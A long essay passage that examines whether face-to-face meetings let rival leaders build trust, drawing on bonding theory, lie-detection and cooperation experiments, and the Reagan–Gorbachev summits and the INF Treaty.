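In his book, Wheeler explains what a bond does but not why some pairs of leaders form one and others do not. Holmes and Wheeler (2019) take up that question in *Social bonding in diplomacy*, where they argue that the way two leaders interact matters as well as who they are. They draw on the American sociologist Randall Collins, who studies "interaction rituals", a term he applies to everyday conversations as well as ceremonies. Collins built on Émile Durkheim's idea that people at a religious ceremony feel a rush of shared excitement, or "collective effervescence", which ties them together afterwards.

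Collins lists four conditions for a successful ritual, and Holmes and Wheeler adapt them to meetings between rivals:

| Condition | What Collins means by it | What it means at a summit |
|---|---|---|
| **Bodily presence** | People are close enough to affect each other physically | The leaders meet in the same place |
| **A boundary to outsiders** | Everyone knows who is taking part and who is not | The leaders talk alone, or ignore the interpreters and advisers around them |
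| **Shared focus** | People attend to the same thing and know that they do | Both accept that fear is driving the conflict and that each has contributed to it |
| **Shared mood** | People have the same emotional experience | Each identifies with the other's interests and sees the other as human |

Shared focus and shared mood strengthen each other. When all four conditions are present, the participants fall into a common rhythm and come away with solidarity and what Collins calls emotional energy, a feeling of confidence and enthusiasm. People usually call the result chemistry, and repeated meetings can make the solidarity last.

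Without the conditions, a meeting may create no bond and leave both leaders bored and tired. It may also create a negative bond of resentment or fear. The worst outcome is domination, in which one leader controls the rhythm of the conversation and the other submits. Holmes and Wheeler's example is the Vienna summit of 1961, after which Kennedy said that Khrushchev had "just beat the hell out of me".

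The most precise evidence for the model comes from about 1,100 four-minute speed dates between men and women, analysed by Daniel McFarland, Dan Jurafsky and Craig Rawlings. Pairs tended to feel a connection when the conversation centred on the woman, with the man expressing sympathy and appreciation and the woman talking about herself. Traits such as height and the way the two people talked both explained much of the variation in whether pairs connected. This supports the claim that interaction matters, although people who are already attracted to each other may also talk differently. The study measured whether people enjoyed each other's company, which is very different from trusting someone with a country's security.

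In diplomacy, the third and fourth conditions are hard to separate from the result. Two leaders who both admit their share of the blame and care about each other's security have already done most of what Wheeler means by bonding. Holmes and Wheeler also accept that leaders may reach this shared understanding only during the meeting. If they do, an adviser could not use the model to predict beforehand whether a summit would go well, though making such predictions was one reason for building it.

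### Finding a bond in the record

Holmes and Wheeler look for moments that the leaders experienced together. After the Geneva summit of 1985, Reagan wrote that he had finally met a Soviet leader he could talk to, and Gorbachev recalled a spark of trust like an electric arc between two poles. A subtler sign would be that the leaders mimicked each other's expressions. In his response to the reviewers, Wheeler adds a second test, that the leaders should have stopped weighing the risk of being cheated by each other.

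Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. Reagan published his recollection in 1990, when he knew the relationship had turned out well, and people remember a first meeting differently after a success. This makes it easy to infer trust from the outcome and then use that trust to explain the outcome. It is even harder to establish that a leader was not calculating, because he may worry about betrayal without telling a note-taker.

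The order of events can be unclear too. In 2018, North Korean leader Kim Jong-un and South Korean president Moon Jae-in talked alone on a bench for half an hour during their summit in Panmunjom. Holmes and Wheeler ask whether the talk helped create a bond or whether the two men wanted to be alone because they already had one. Leaders are also more likely to meet when an agreement is within reach, which would make meetings look more productive than they are. To sort out cause and effect, Holmes and Wheeler recommend tracing meetings step by step through declassified transcripts. They also suggest wearable sensors that measure how closely two people's speech patterns match, though rival leaders seem unlikely to agree to wear them.

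Direct observation avoids some of these problems. In *The Micro-sociology of Peace Talks*, Bramsen describes a week she spent watching negotiations between the Philippine government and communist rebels in 2017. The negotiators exchanged high-fives after a good session, and everyone laughed when a government representative proposed paying for land reform by splitting the rebels' "revolutionary taxes". At other times they stared at their phones with half-closed eyes. Bramsen blames the formal setting for this, with its rows of advisers and observers behind each team, and notes that the two sides reached most of their agreements outside the formal sessions. Her account fits Collins's conditions about focus and outsiders.

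But President Rodrigo Duterte called off the talks later that year. Bramsen warns that friendly relations between negotiators may not change relations between the leaders they represent, who are not in the room. A summit avoids this problem because the leaders themselves attend.

Her most telling example comes from the Syrian peace talks in Geneva, where the government's delegation refused to join several social activities with the opposition. A UN diplomat who was there said the delegation did this deliberately, to avoid forming bonds. The Syrian government apparently thought bonding was effective enough to endanger its negotiating position. The example also shows how easily a party that doesn't want to soften can stay away.

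### Objections to Wheeler's theory

Stein mainly objects that Wheeler's account requires too much. Leaders must be sensitive to the security dilemma, meet in person, see each other as human, bond, and rethink their identities and interests, and the process fails if any of these is missing. If each step had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had been achieved, all five would happen about one time in six. Stein concludes that the argument may be "elegant but largely irrelevant" to most of international politics.

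Wheeler's own three cases give little support to the idea that a meeting can create trust. Only the American and Soviet leaders formed a bond that led to a lasting change. Vajpayee and Sharif bonded, but Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, destroyed their peace process by attacking India at Kargil. In the third case, Barack Obama and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, never met, so no one can know what a meeting would have achieved. One success is also too few to separate the effect of a bond from the effects of other events. In *Trusting enemies*, a mostly favourable review, Hosking (2019) questions how changes of identity and suspension worked in the historical cases and points to the background work of other officials.

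Wheeler replies that his theory covers more than the rare cases of complete trust. He sees leaders' relationships as ranging between calculation and complete trust, with Bush and Gorbachev showing that a partial bond can exist alongside calculation. This makes the theory apply more widely but also makes it less distinctive. If Bush went on estimating risks after he had bonded with Gorbachev, Kydd's model can describe his behavior, with the bond as one influence on his estimate.

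Wheeler largely concedes another of the reviewers' points, that he has not explained how trust spreads from two leaders to their armies, officials and publics. A leader can be sincere and still unable to deliver, as Sharif was. Wheeler's most encouraging example is the friendship between Charles de Gaulle and Konrad Adenauer, who prayed together in Reims cathedral in July 1962. In *Can Adversaries Become Friends?*, he credits their bond with cementing the reconciliation of France and Germany. But the two countries were already becoming economically and politically dependent on each other, which also contributed a great deal to the reconciliation.

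The most serious danger is that a leader will trust the wrong person. Van de Wetering thinks Wheeler should have said much more about Chamberlain and Hitler, which Wheeler mentions only as a case that historians fiercely debate. Wheeler accepts that sensitivity to a rival's fears becomes dangerous if the rival is an aggressor, and that a meeting cannot guarantee that a leader's hunch about the rival is right. Holmes and Wheeler add that an aggressive state might exploit the other side's empathy. They leave open whether leaders with completely opposed goals can bond.

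Wheeler and Holmes call the deliberate version of this danger "fake bonding". Wheeler applies the term to Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un, who met in Singapore in June 2018. Trump said they had a "very special bond" and that he trusted Kim, and he cancelled military exercises with South Korea that he called "very provocative". Kim refrained from testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. Their second summit failed in February 2019, and in May North Korea tested short-range missiles. Trump said he did not regard the tests as a breach of trust.

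Stein takes this as evidence that bonded trust is not enough to produce an agreement. Wheeler replies that outsiders could not yet know whether the bond was real. Both leaders might have been faking it to get a better deal, or Kim alone might have been lulling Trump into concessions. Wheeler also relays Holmes's suggestion that a bond both men were faking could become genuine over time. These possibilities are reasonable, but they make the theory less useful as a guide to action. A leader who enjoys the other's company is unlikely to tell a real bond from a false one if a scholar with no stake in the matter cannot do so without secret records.

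Yarhi-Milo also asked whether sensitivity to a rival's fears is part of a leader's character or comes with experience. Wheeler said he and Holmes were studying three traits that might predict it: a readiness to trust people outside one's own group, attention to how one comes across to others, and reliance on intuition. A leader who trusts strangers and follows his instincts would be well placed to end an unnecessary conflict, but he would also be easy for an insincere rival to deceive.

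### Can leaders bond by video?

Collins doubts that people can bond as strongly at a distance. Email lacks the rhythm of live conversation, and he observes that powerful people still nearly always meet in person for important business. Holmes and Wheeler suggest that video might also fall short because it usually shows only the head, may miss brief expressions, and leaves both leaders unsure who is listening off camera, which undermines the boundary between them and outsiders. In William & Mary's *FaceTime vs. face time*, an interview from Trump's first term, Holmes asks why leaders would take a high-emissions flight to negotiate a climate agreement if a video call would do. Their travel shows that they value meeting in person, but they could be wrong about its benefits.

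The pandemic forced diplomats to try negotiating without meeting in person. The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments negotiate, had been hosting an average of 143 meetings of ministers and 200 of ambassadors a year, according to Maurer and Wright. In-person meetings stopped abruptly in mid-March 2020.

Hagemann and Bramsen studied what happened to peace mediation when it moved online. More people could take part, the parties could meet more often, and differences in power had less effect on the conversation. But the technology interrupted conversation and put confidentiality at risk. Most importantly, in their view, the parties lost the small experiences of being in a room together that help create trust. In a Lund University interview about the research, the answer to whether video could replace physical meetings was a firm no, especially in heated conflicts.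 Video could still keep the parties in contact between physical meetings and so preserve some of what they had gained there.

Research on the EU gives a more favourable picture. In *Taking trust online*, Eggeling and Versloot draw on fieldwork at the Council between 2018 and 2021, before the pandemic and during the lockdowns, and find that digital tools had become indispensable to how diplomats there practised trust when they shared information. The two results are compatible because Council diplomats represent friendly governments and had been meeting constantly for years, so they could draw on trust that warring parties have yet to build.

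None of this research compares rival heads of government who met in person with similar rivals who met by video. Some of the doubts about video may also come from academic habit. *Beyond Bodily Co‐Presence*, a study of online interaction rituals, points out that sociologists in Collins's tradition tend to treat online contact as a weak substitute because their field began with the study of face-to-face interaction.

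Wheeler and Holmes have themselves become more interested in what could stand in for bodily presence, which they considered in *The strength of weak bonds* (Wheeler and Holmes 2021). *Interpersonal Diplomacy* (Holmes and Wheeler 2026) examines how leaders use letters and virtual technology when they cannot meet. One of its main cases follows the relationship between Kennedy and Khrushchev from distrust in 1961 to trust in 1963. Their only summit, in Vienna, had gone badly, so whatever trust they had by 1963 must have grown mainly through letters, intermediaries and the experience of getting through the missile crisis.

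## How well can people judge a stranger's sincerity?

Holmes's and Wheeler's theories both depend on leaders being reasonably good judges of people. Psychologists have tested this ability for decades, mostly by having some people lie or tell the truth and asking others to guess which they are doing.

### Telling lies from truths

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without a polygraph or special training. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 statements lasting a little under a minute, half of them lies. On average, judges were right 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 48% of the lies, because people lean towards believing what they hear.

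This effect is larger than most that social psychologists study, and it is also very stable. Among 292 groups of judges, the best was right 73% of the time and the worst 31%, but results this far from the average tended to come from small studies, where luck matters more. The average does depend on how many of the statements are lies, because judges tend to believe people. Bond and DePaulo estimate that judges would be right about 60% of the time if nobody lied and 48% of the time if everybody did. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) revisits their data to examine this tendency and the even split between lies and truths.

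Faces are a poor guide to whether a stranger is lying. Judges who watched silent video were right about half the time, and those who could hear the speaker did a few points better. Reading a transcript worked about as well as seeing and hearing the person, and judges who could see only a face had no measurable ability to tell lies from truths. These results are hard to reconcile with Holmes's expectation that fleeting expressions give liars away. *I Told You So!*, a more recent experiment, compared video with sound, audio alone and transcripts, and found that the format made little difference.

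People may fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs. Hartwig and Bond tested both explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) and found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence, which accomplished politicians seldom give. But better advice about what to look for might not help much. DePaulo and colleagues (2003) examined 158 possible signs of lying across 120 studies and found that nearly three quarters had no connection with it.

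### Professionals, high stakes and other cultures

In 20 direct comparisons that Bond and DePaulo collected, police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others who meet liars at work were no more accurate than other people judging the same statements. Across the wider literature they were more suspicious, but being more suspicious means catching more liars and also disbelieving more honest people.

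Paul Ekman and others have objected that most laboratory lies are trivial, and that someone with a lot to lose would find it harder to hide their feelings. Researchers have since studied lies told by murderers and during criminal interrogations, and people's accuracy at detecting them has stayed within a few points of 50%. In experiments that gave some speakers an extra reason to succeed, those speakers' lies were slightly easier to catch, but a comparison across all the studies shows no such difference.

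The clearer effect of high stakes is to make people look dishonest. On silent video, judges believed 54% of speakers with no special incentive and 47% of those who badly wanted to be believed. Bond and DePaulo think a speaker who fears being doubted comes to resemble the popular image of a liar. A sincere leader desperate to prevent a war might look shifty for this reason.

Levine (2018) notes that beliefs about how liars behave are similar across cultures, religions and languages, and that people all over the world expect liars to avoid eye contact. Leaders from different countries may therefore make the same mistakes about each other, though shared beliefs don't show how accurately people judge foreigners. Many of the judges in Bond and DePaulo's studies attended the same university as the speakers, and Bond and DePaulo suspect that people trust outsiders less. If so, rival leaders would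 start out more suspicious than these students but no better at spotting lies.

### What a good impression is worth

If leaders judged the same thousand rivals, 300 of whom are sincere, as accurately as the people in the experiments judged strangers, they would judge 184 of the sincere rivals (61%) and 367 of the insincere ones (52%) truthful. Of the 551 rivals who made a good impression, 184 would be sincere. By Bayes' rule, a government that began with a belief of 0.30 that a rival was sincere should raise it to 0.33 after a good impression.

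A bad impression should lower the government's estimate to 0.26. Either way, the estimate is still far below the trust threshold of 2/3, so the government should do what it would have done without the meeting. A single good impression would change the decision only if the estimate had started at about 0.63 or higher, already close to the threshold.

Raising the belief from 0.30 to 2/3 would take about ten good impressions in a row, and they would have to be independent. Impressions from ten advisers at the same table would not be independent, because the advisers are all watching the same performance. One good impression would be enough if it came from a judge who was right about 82% of the time with both honest and dishonest people. If a leader matched the best of the 292 groups, at 73%, one good impression would raise the belief only to 0.54.

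### Interviews and the feeling of insight

A summit lasts longer than a minute and the leaders can ask questions, so job interviews are a closer comparison. They show how easily a conversation can feel informative when it is not. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grades for one semester. The researchers also gave the interviewers the student's previous grade average and told them it was the best single predictor.

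Some of the interviewees secretly stopped answering honestly halfway through. They looked at the first letters of the last two words in each question and answered yes if both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. None of these interviews broke down. The interviewers who received these answers felt they had learned as much about the person as the other interviewers did, and their predictions were no less accurate.

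Most of the interviewers also predicted the grades of a student they had not met, using only the written information. These predictions correlated at 0.61 with the actual grades, compared with 0.31 for predictions made after an interview. Using the previous grade average alone would have given a correlation of 0.65. The researchers think irrelevant details from the conversation distracted the interviewers from the one useful fact, the previous grade average.

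When Dana and colleagues had 64 other students watch recorded interviews, the interviews did not make predictions worse this time. Predictions were about equally poor with and without an interview. But 19 of the 32 students who had watched a random interview thought it was genuine, even after learning that half of the recordings were random. In a third study, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none.

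Predicting grades is a different task from judging sincerity, and these were amateur interviewers. But experienced interviewers have done badly too. In 1979 the Texas legislature forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had rejected largely because of their interviews. By the end of their first postgraduate year, these students had done as well as those the school had originally preferred.

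A leader preparing for a summit also has a file with records of the rival's past conduct and intelligence estimates. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders prefer vivid personal impressions to this material, and the interview experiments suggest that this preference could make their judgments less accurate. Leaders are unlikely to notice their errors, because most people think they are good at judging sincerity. In the survey *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities*, 82% of participants said they could detect lies.

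### Predicting who will cooperate

People do better when they have to predict what someone will do to them. In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had 99 people talk in groups of three for half an hour. Everyone knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A player who planned to defect therefore had a reason to seem friendly. The participants still predicted one another's choices better than chance.

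Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and pooled them with the original and two other replications. Players showed some ability to predict their partner's choice in two of the new experiments but none in the third, which had 60 people. Across all six, the odds that players expected cooperation were about 2.2 times as high when the partner went on to cooperate as when the partner defected. The comparable figure for telling lies from truths in Bond and DePaulo's analysis is about 1.5, so a conversation with something at stake does seem to reveal more than a short recording.

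The results varied more between experiments than chance would explain, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.6. Sparks and colleagues also note that predictions seem to be worse when people are not expecting a game, or when they see only pictures or video of the other player. Manson, Gervais and Kline summarized their result in the title of a 2013 paper, "Defectors cannot be detected during 'small talk' with strangers". A leader may therefore learn less about a rival's sincerity from a relaxed dinner than from a conversation about the agreement itself.

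Even this better performance would not bring belief close to the trust threshold of 2/3. If players predict cooperation for half of those who will defect, odds 2.2 times as high mean that they predict it for 69% of those who will cooperate. A prediction of cooperation should then raise the belief that someone will cooperate from 0.30 to 0.37. It would take about five independent predictions of this kind to reach the threshold. Under any other assumption about how trusting the players are, a single prediction could not raise the belief above 0.48.

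He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, help to explain where the information comes from. They had students in Amsterdam play a prisoner's dilemma once, with different amounts of contact beforehand, and asked them how likely their partner was to cooperate. After excluding pairs who broke the rules or were friends, they had results for 276 people:

| Contact before choosing | Players who cooperated | How much likelier players thought cooperation was from actual cooperators than from defectors |
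|---|---|---|
| **None** (they met afterwards) | 21% | 6 points |
| **Ten seconds together in silence** | 24% | 2 points |
| **Two minutes' talk, without promises** | 43% | 16 points |
| **Two minutes' talk, with promises allowed** | 77% | 37 points |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be chance, so the players learned almost nothing from looking at a partner. They learned a good deal from talking, especially when they could make promises. This fits the finding that a transcript is about as useful as a video.

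The promises were surprisingly good evidence of who would cooperate. Of the 57 players who cooperated after unrestricted talk, 54 had promised to, compared with 7 of the 17 who defected. A promise was 2.3 times as likely from a cooperator, which is enough to raise the estimated chance that a player will cooperate from 30% to 50%. Fearon's account of cheap talk implies that every defector should have made the same promise, but ten did not, perhaps because many people dislike lying even when they would gain from it.

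In this experiment, a player who deceived a cooperative partner gained €4. A leader hoping to gain a decisive military advantage seems unlikely to share the players' scruples. On some television game shows, contestants talk freely before choosing whether to cooperate. If they could recognise cooperators and responded in kind, partners' choices should tend to match. He and colleagues cite two studies of such shows, and neither found that they did. This is only indirect evidence, because a selfish contestant may recognise a cooperator and defect anyway.

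### Talking makes people cooperate

The Amsterdam table also shows that cooperation rose from 21% to 77% when players could talk freely, an effect separate from whether people predict well. This agrees with a large body of earlier work. Drawing on a 1995 review by David Sally and a later one by Daniel Balliet, He et al. put the average gain in cooperation from meeting and talking at 40 percentage points.

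Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates of how communication affects cooperation. Overall, communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect for this kind of research. Face-to-face discussion raised it by 1.21 standard deviations, and written messages by 0.46. This is the best laboratory evidence that leaders gain something from meeting that they could not get by exchanging letters, although the studies of written messages may also have differed in other ways.

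It is less clear why talking has this effect. In one study, He and colleagues looked at how often players with a given expectation of their partner cooperated when promises were impossible. From this they calculated that players' more hopeful expectations after unrestricted talk would alone have produced 62% cooperation. They attributed the remaining 15 percentage points to players feeling bound by their promises. By this estimate, about three quarters of the gain came from changed expectations and a quarter from commitment.

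He and colleagues call the larger part "type recognition", but they calculated it from what players believed, whether or not those beliefs were right. In Amsterdam the players' optimism was justified, since they put the chance of cooperation at 70% on average and 77% of their partners cooperated. If most partners had planned not to cooperate, the same rise in optimism would have made the players easier to exploit.

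Other evidence suggests that promises mostly reveal who is trustworthy and do less to make people trustworthy. In an experiment by Ismayilov and Potters, described by He and colleagues, people tended to keep a written promise even when they knew the other player had never received it. This matters for a summit because a promise might change an insincere rival if it creates a sense of obligation, but not if it only reveals character.

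*Intragroup communication in social dilemmas* (Hoenow and Pourviseh, 2024) reports a field experiment in small communities, where communication helped mainly among people who were socially more distant, and people with close ties needed it less. This is encouraging for leaders who barely know each other, but social distance within a community is very different from hostility between states.

Talking greatly increases cooperation on average, but a leader cannot assume that every format will. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers made public statements before playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication had no effect on cooperation, and cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to what they would do.

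### How leaders differ from students

Repeated meetings give each leader a chance to learn how the other normally behaves. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo collected, people who had already seen a speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. Familiarity also made judges more willing to believe the speaker. Taking part in the conversation had the same effect: people believed 65% of what their conversation partners told them, while onlookers believed about 56%. A leader who wants a second opinion should probably ask someone who watched the meeting without taking part.

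Briefings should help more. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* describes a game in which players could work out how improbable an opponent's claims were. They caught only 36% of the lies but made relatively few false accusations. On a standard measure, they told lies from truths about three times as well as the typical judge in Bond and DePaulo's analysis. The best players paid most attention to the odds, while others relied too much on their own behaviour and became suspicious when they had been lying themselves.

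A government can check a rival's claims against satellite pictures and intercepted messages. This is closer than reading faces to how people catch liars in everyday life. When researchers ask people how they discovered a lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. A meeting can help by getting the rival to make claims that officials can check, but the leader's impression of the rival's face adds little to that process.

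The Amsterdam students spoke their native language, but a leader using an interpreter sees the rival's expression before hearing the words in someone else's voice. This delay probably harms the leader's judgment of sincerity less than it seems to, because most of the useful information is in the words. It may do more harm to bonding, which depends on a shared rhythm.

Practice makes deception harder to detect. Lies that people have had time to prepare are harder to catch, and leaders arrive at summits with prepared positions. They have also spent their careers persuading audiences, and politicians who seemed insincere would have had trouble reaching the top. The students in the experiments, by contrast, lied because a researcher asked them to, and many were presumably bad at it.

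No laboratory can reproduce the stakes of a meeting between nuclear powers, so a leader planning a war might show signs that a student lying for course credit does not. Bond and DePaulo give a reason to doubt this, arguing that high stakes seldom make liars feel guilty and more often make the lie easier to justify. A leader who believes that deceiving an enemy will protect the country may have no guilt to hide.

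## How much did personal trust between Reagan and Gorbachev matter?

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev held four summits between November 1985 and June 1988. In that time they agreed to destroy an entire class of nuclear missiles, and Reagan took back his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire". Holmes and Wheeler both use the case to show what leaders can achieve by meeting in person. The case is also unusually well documented, with minutes from both governments, diaries, and notes from meetings of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee. Historians can therefore compare what the leaders told each other with what they told their colleagues.

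Besides personal trust, scholars have offered three main explanations for the change. Kydd stresses costly signals. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth stress Soviet economic decline, and others stress the ideas that Gorbachev brought to office. Several of these could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about the record:

| Explanation | What the record should show |
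|---|---|
| **Personal trust** | The leaders think better of each other after meeting, and concessions follow |
| **Costly signals** | American opinion improves after Soviet concessions, even among people who never met Gorbachev |
| **Economic decline** | Soviet leaders give cost as their reason for conceding, and conservatives go along |
| **New ideas** | Gorbachev's circle had its plans before he met Reagan, and his rivals for the leadership would have rejected them |

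### Geneva, November 1985

Shortly before the first summit, Reagan dictated his opinion of Gorbachev, who had come to power that March. In *Memorandum Dictated by Reagan*, Reagan (1985) called him highly intelligent and "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals". He thought Gorbachev would want an arms agreement only to relieve an economy stagnating under the burden of defence. He also believed the Soviets were planning a war that they hoped to win without fighting. US intelligence analysts expected little change either. In an estimate from the same month as the memorandum, quoted by Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) in *Trust or verification?*, they predicted that Gorbachev's domestic measures would be "activist but essentially conservative".

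Reagan and Gorbachev discussed trust almost at once, according to the American minutes in the Reagan Library's *Geneva Meeting Memoranda of Conversation* (2026). Alone with Gorbachev and the interpreters, Reagan said that countries arm because they mistrust each other, and suggested dealing with suspicion before weapons. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet Union wished the United States no harm and was not playing a "two-faced game". He ended by sharing a confidential warning from Soviet scientists that a major earthquake was likely in California or Nevada within three years.

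Their main quarrel was over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. Gorbachev feared that the United States could strike first and then use the shield to stop whatever missiles the Soviet Union had left. Reagan promised to share the technology. That afternoon, by a fire in a pool house, Gorbachev pointed out that the Americans did not believe the Soviet pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and asked why he should believe Reagan's promise. Reagan proposed putting it in a signed agreement and remarked that the two of them might not always be there.

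The next morning Gorbachev asked Reagan, with some emotion, why he would not believe that the Soviet Union would never attack, and repeated the question before Reagan could answer. Reagan replied that no individual could ask Americans to rely on his personal faith rather than on a sound defence. As far as historians can tell, both men were sincere, but neither could prove it by saying so, because an insincere leader could have given the same assurances.

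This fits poorly with Holmes's view that leaders can read each other's intentions in person. By the fire, Gorbachev said he could understand "on a human level" why strategic defence had captured Reagan's imagination. Yet the next day he still suggested that the Americans might want SDI for a first strike, or for the military spending it would bring. He doubted Reagan's offer to share SDI because the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. He judged Reagan's promise by American conduct, as a sceptic would have advised, and a long private talk with Reagan had not changed his mind.

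Reagan and Gorbachev did get on. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, describe private talks that all overran, and quote Reagan telling his chief of staff, "You could almost get to like the guy." Gorbachev praised the spirit of the meeting but complained that Reagan had been facile and intransigent. In January 1986 he published a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, giving Reagan one day's notice. Reagan called it "a hell of a propaganda move" and stopped writing his letters to Gorbachev by hand, to show his displeasure without mentioning it.

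### Reykjavik, October 1986

Gorbachev asked for the second meeting. He told colleagues beforehand that it was no use making offers they knew the Americans would refuse, according to notes published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. Reagan's staff expected Gorbachev to be coy and advised Reagan to "smoke him out". Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) point out in *The Reykjavik File* how wrong this expectation was. Gorbachev arrived with an offer to halve both sides' long-range nuclear forces and remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, both would keep to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences for at least ten more years and confine research on space weapons to laboratories.

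By the second afternoon, Reagan and Gorbachev were discussing eliminating all ballistic missiles, or perhaps all nuclear weapons; the minutes are unclear. The deal failed because Reagan would not accept the word "laboratories". Gorbachev said that people at home would call him a dummy if he gave way, and Reagan said that the American right was already "kicking his brains out". The previous night, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov had told the American negotiators that his side could not accept their proposals because they required "an exceptional level of trust". According to the Soviet transcript, but not the American one, Reagan told Gorbachev at the end that he did not think Gorbachev had wanted an agreement anyway.

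It is hard to know what Gorbachev thought of Reagan after the summit. On the flight home he said he was "even more of an optimist". Anatoly Chernyaev, his foreign policy adviser, later claimed Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in his inner circle as he had before. But two days after the summit, according to the notes in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), Gorbachev told the Politburo that Reagan had shown "extreme primitivism", a "caveman outlook" and "intellectual impotence". He added that Reagan could not even look him in the eye when they said goodbye.

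Savranskaya and Blanton regard these insults as standard ideological criticism. They may be right, since Gorbachev had just offered enormous cuts and needed to look tough in front of his colleagues. But the later recollections may be too warm. Wheeler and colleagues point out that in his memoirs Gorbachev called an April 1987 meeting with George Shultz, the US secretary of state, a "milestone", but at the time he complained to the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new. Gorbachev's actions are probably better evidence of his trust in Reagan than anything he said about him.

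### The 1987 treaty and its inspections

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev insisted on treating his proposals as a single package. In February 1987 he agreed to negotiate separately on medium-range missiles. In April he offered to remove Soviet shorter-range missiles from Europe, where the United States had no equivalent. By July he had accepted inspections of factories and storage sites and proposed abolishing both kinds of missile everywhere.

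Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington that December. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Each side first declared how many of these missiles it had and where it kept them. Inspectors then visited the declared sites to check the figures, watched crews destroy the missiles, and returned to confirm that the sites had closed. For 13 years, each side could also inspect sites at short notice, starting with 20 visits a year and falling to 10. Inspectors also lived outside one missile plant in each country and checked what left it. The Americans chose Votkinsk, in the Urals, because the plant still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that closely resembled part of a banned one.

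At the signing, Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". Wheeler and colleagues argue that intrusive inspection depends on trust, because a government that lets in a rival's inspectors makes itself vulnerable. In 1986 the Soviet military and the KGB strongly opposed even the inspection of military activities in Europe. When the Politburo discussed it, the chief of the general staff repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of treason. A common opposing view is that governments verify because they do not trust each other. The Obama administration took this view when it defended its 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, insisting that the agreement rested on verification and not on trust.

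People disagree partly because they have different risks in mind. Inspection reduces the inspecting side's need for trust, because it no longer has to take its rival's word, but the side being inspected has to trust that the other will not misuse what it learns.

In the model of trust, inspections lower the trust a government needs before it will sign a treaty. Suppose they catch cheating early enough for the victim to recover, so that the payoff for being exploited is 1.6 instead of 0. The trust threshold then falls from 2/3 to about 0.29, so a government that puts the chance of sincerity at only 0.30 would sign. Reagan could therefore have accepted the treaty without trusting Gorbachev any more than he had in 1985.

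Gorbachev's acceptance of inspections is better evidence of trust, but it has another explanation. Hunt and Reynolds connect it to his new belief that the Soviet Union needed only enough weapons for a reasonable defence, which made it less important to hide the exact size of its arsenal. If he thought he had less to lose from inspections, he needed less trust to allow them. The Americans were unwilling to accept inspections as extensive as those Gorbachev proposed in April 1987. By the standard of Wheeler and colleagues, this suggests that he trusted them more than they trusted him.

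### When did Reagan change his mind?

Reagan wanted to talk to Soviet leaders well before he met Gorbachev. He wrote to Gorbachev's predecessors, and in January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech that imagined a Russian couple and an American couple discovering how much they had in common. His view of the Soviet Union changed later, and slowly. In May 1987, after two summits and several Soviet concessions, he assured his friend William Buckley that he still considered the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

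A year later, on 31 May 1988, a reporter in Red Square asked Reagan whether he still thought so. He answered that he had been talking about "another time, another era". During that year, the two sides had signed the INF Treaty, and Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan, which the Soviet Union had invaded in 1979. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had told Shultz in confidence in September 1987 that the troops would leave.

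This order of events supports Kydd. Reagan warmed to Gorbachev as a person at Geneva, but for at least 18 months this did little to change his opinion of the state that Gorbachev led. The timing is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Gorbachev had sent word in March asking Reagan to make such a statement. Reagan may have changed his mind some months before he said so, or have been partly doing Gorbachev a favour.

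Reagan's 1985 memorandum suggests that the earlier concessions did not convince him because he already attributed them to Soviet economic trouble. In the earlier example, a troop withdrawal raised the belief that a rival was sincere from 0.30 to 0.68, because only 16% of insincere rivals would make one. If a shortage of money led 60% of insincere rivals to withdraw troops, the belief would rise only to 0.36. Economic decline is therefore an alternative to personal trust as an explanation of Gorbachev's conduct, and it also makes that conduct weaker evidence of his sincerity.

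Kydd argues that Gorbachev's signals became harder to explain away. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A leader who only wanted to save money could have kept the divisions best placed to attack Western Europe. But the speech came six months after Reagan's remark in Red Square, so it can help explain why other Americans changed their minds, but not why Reagan did.

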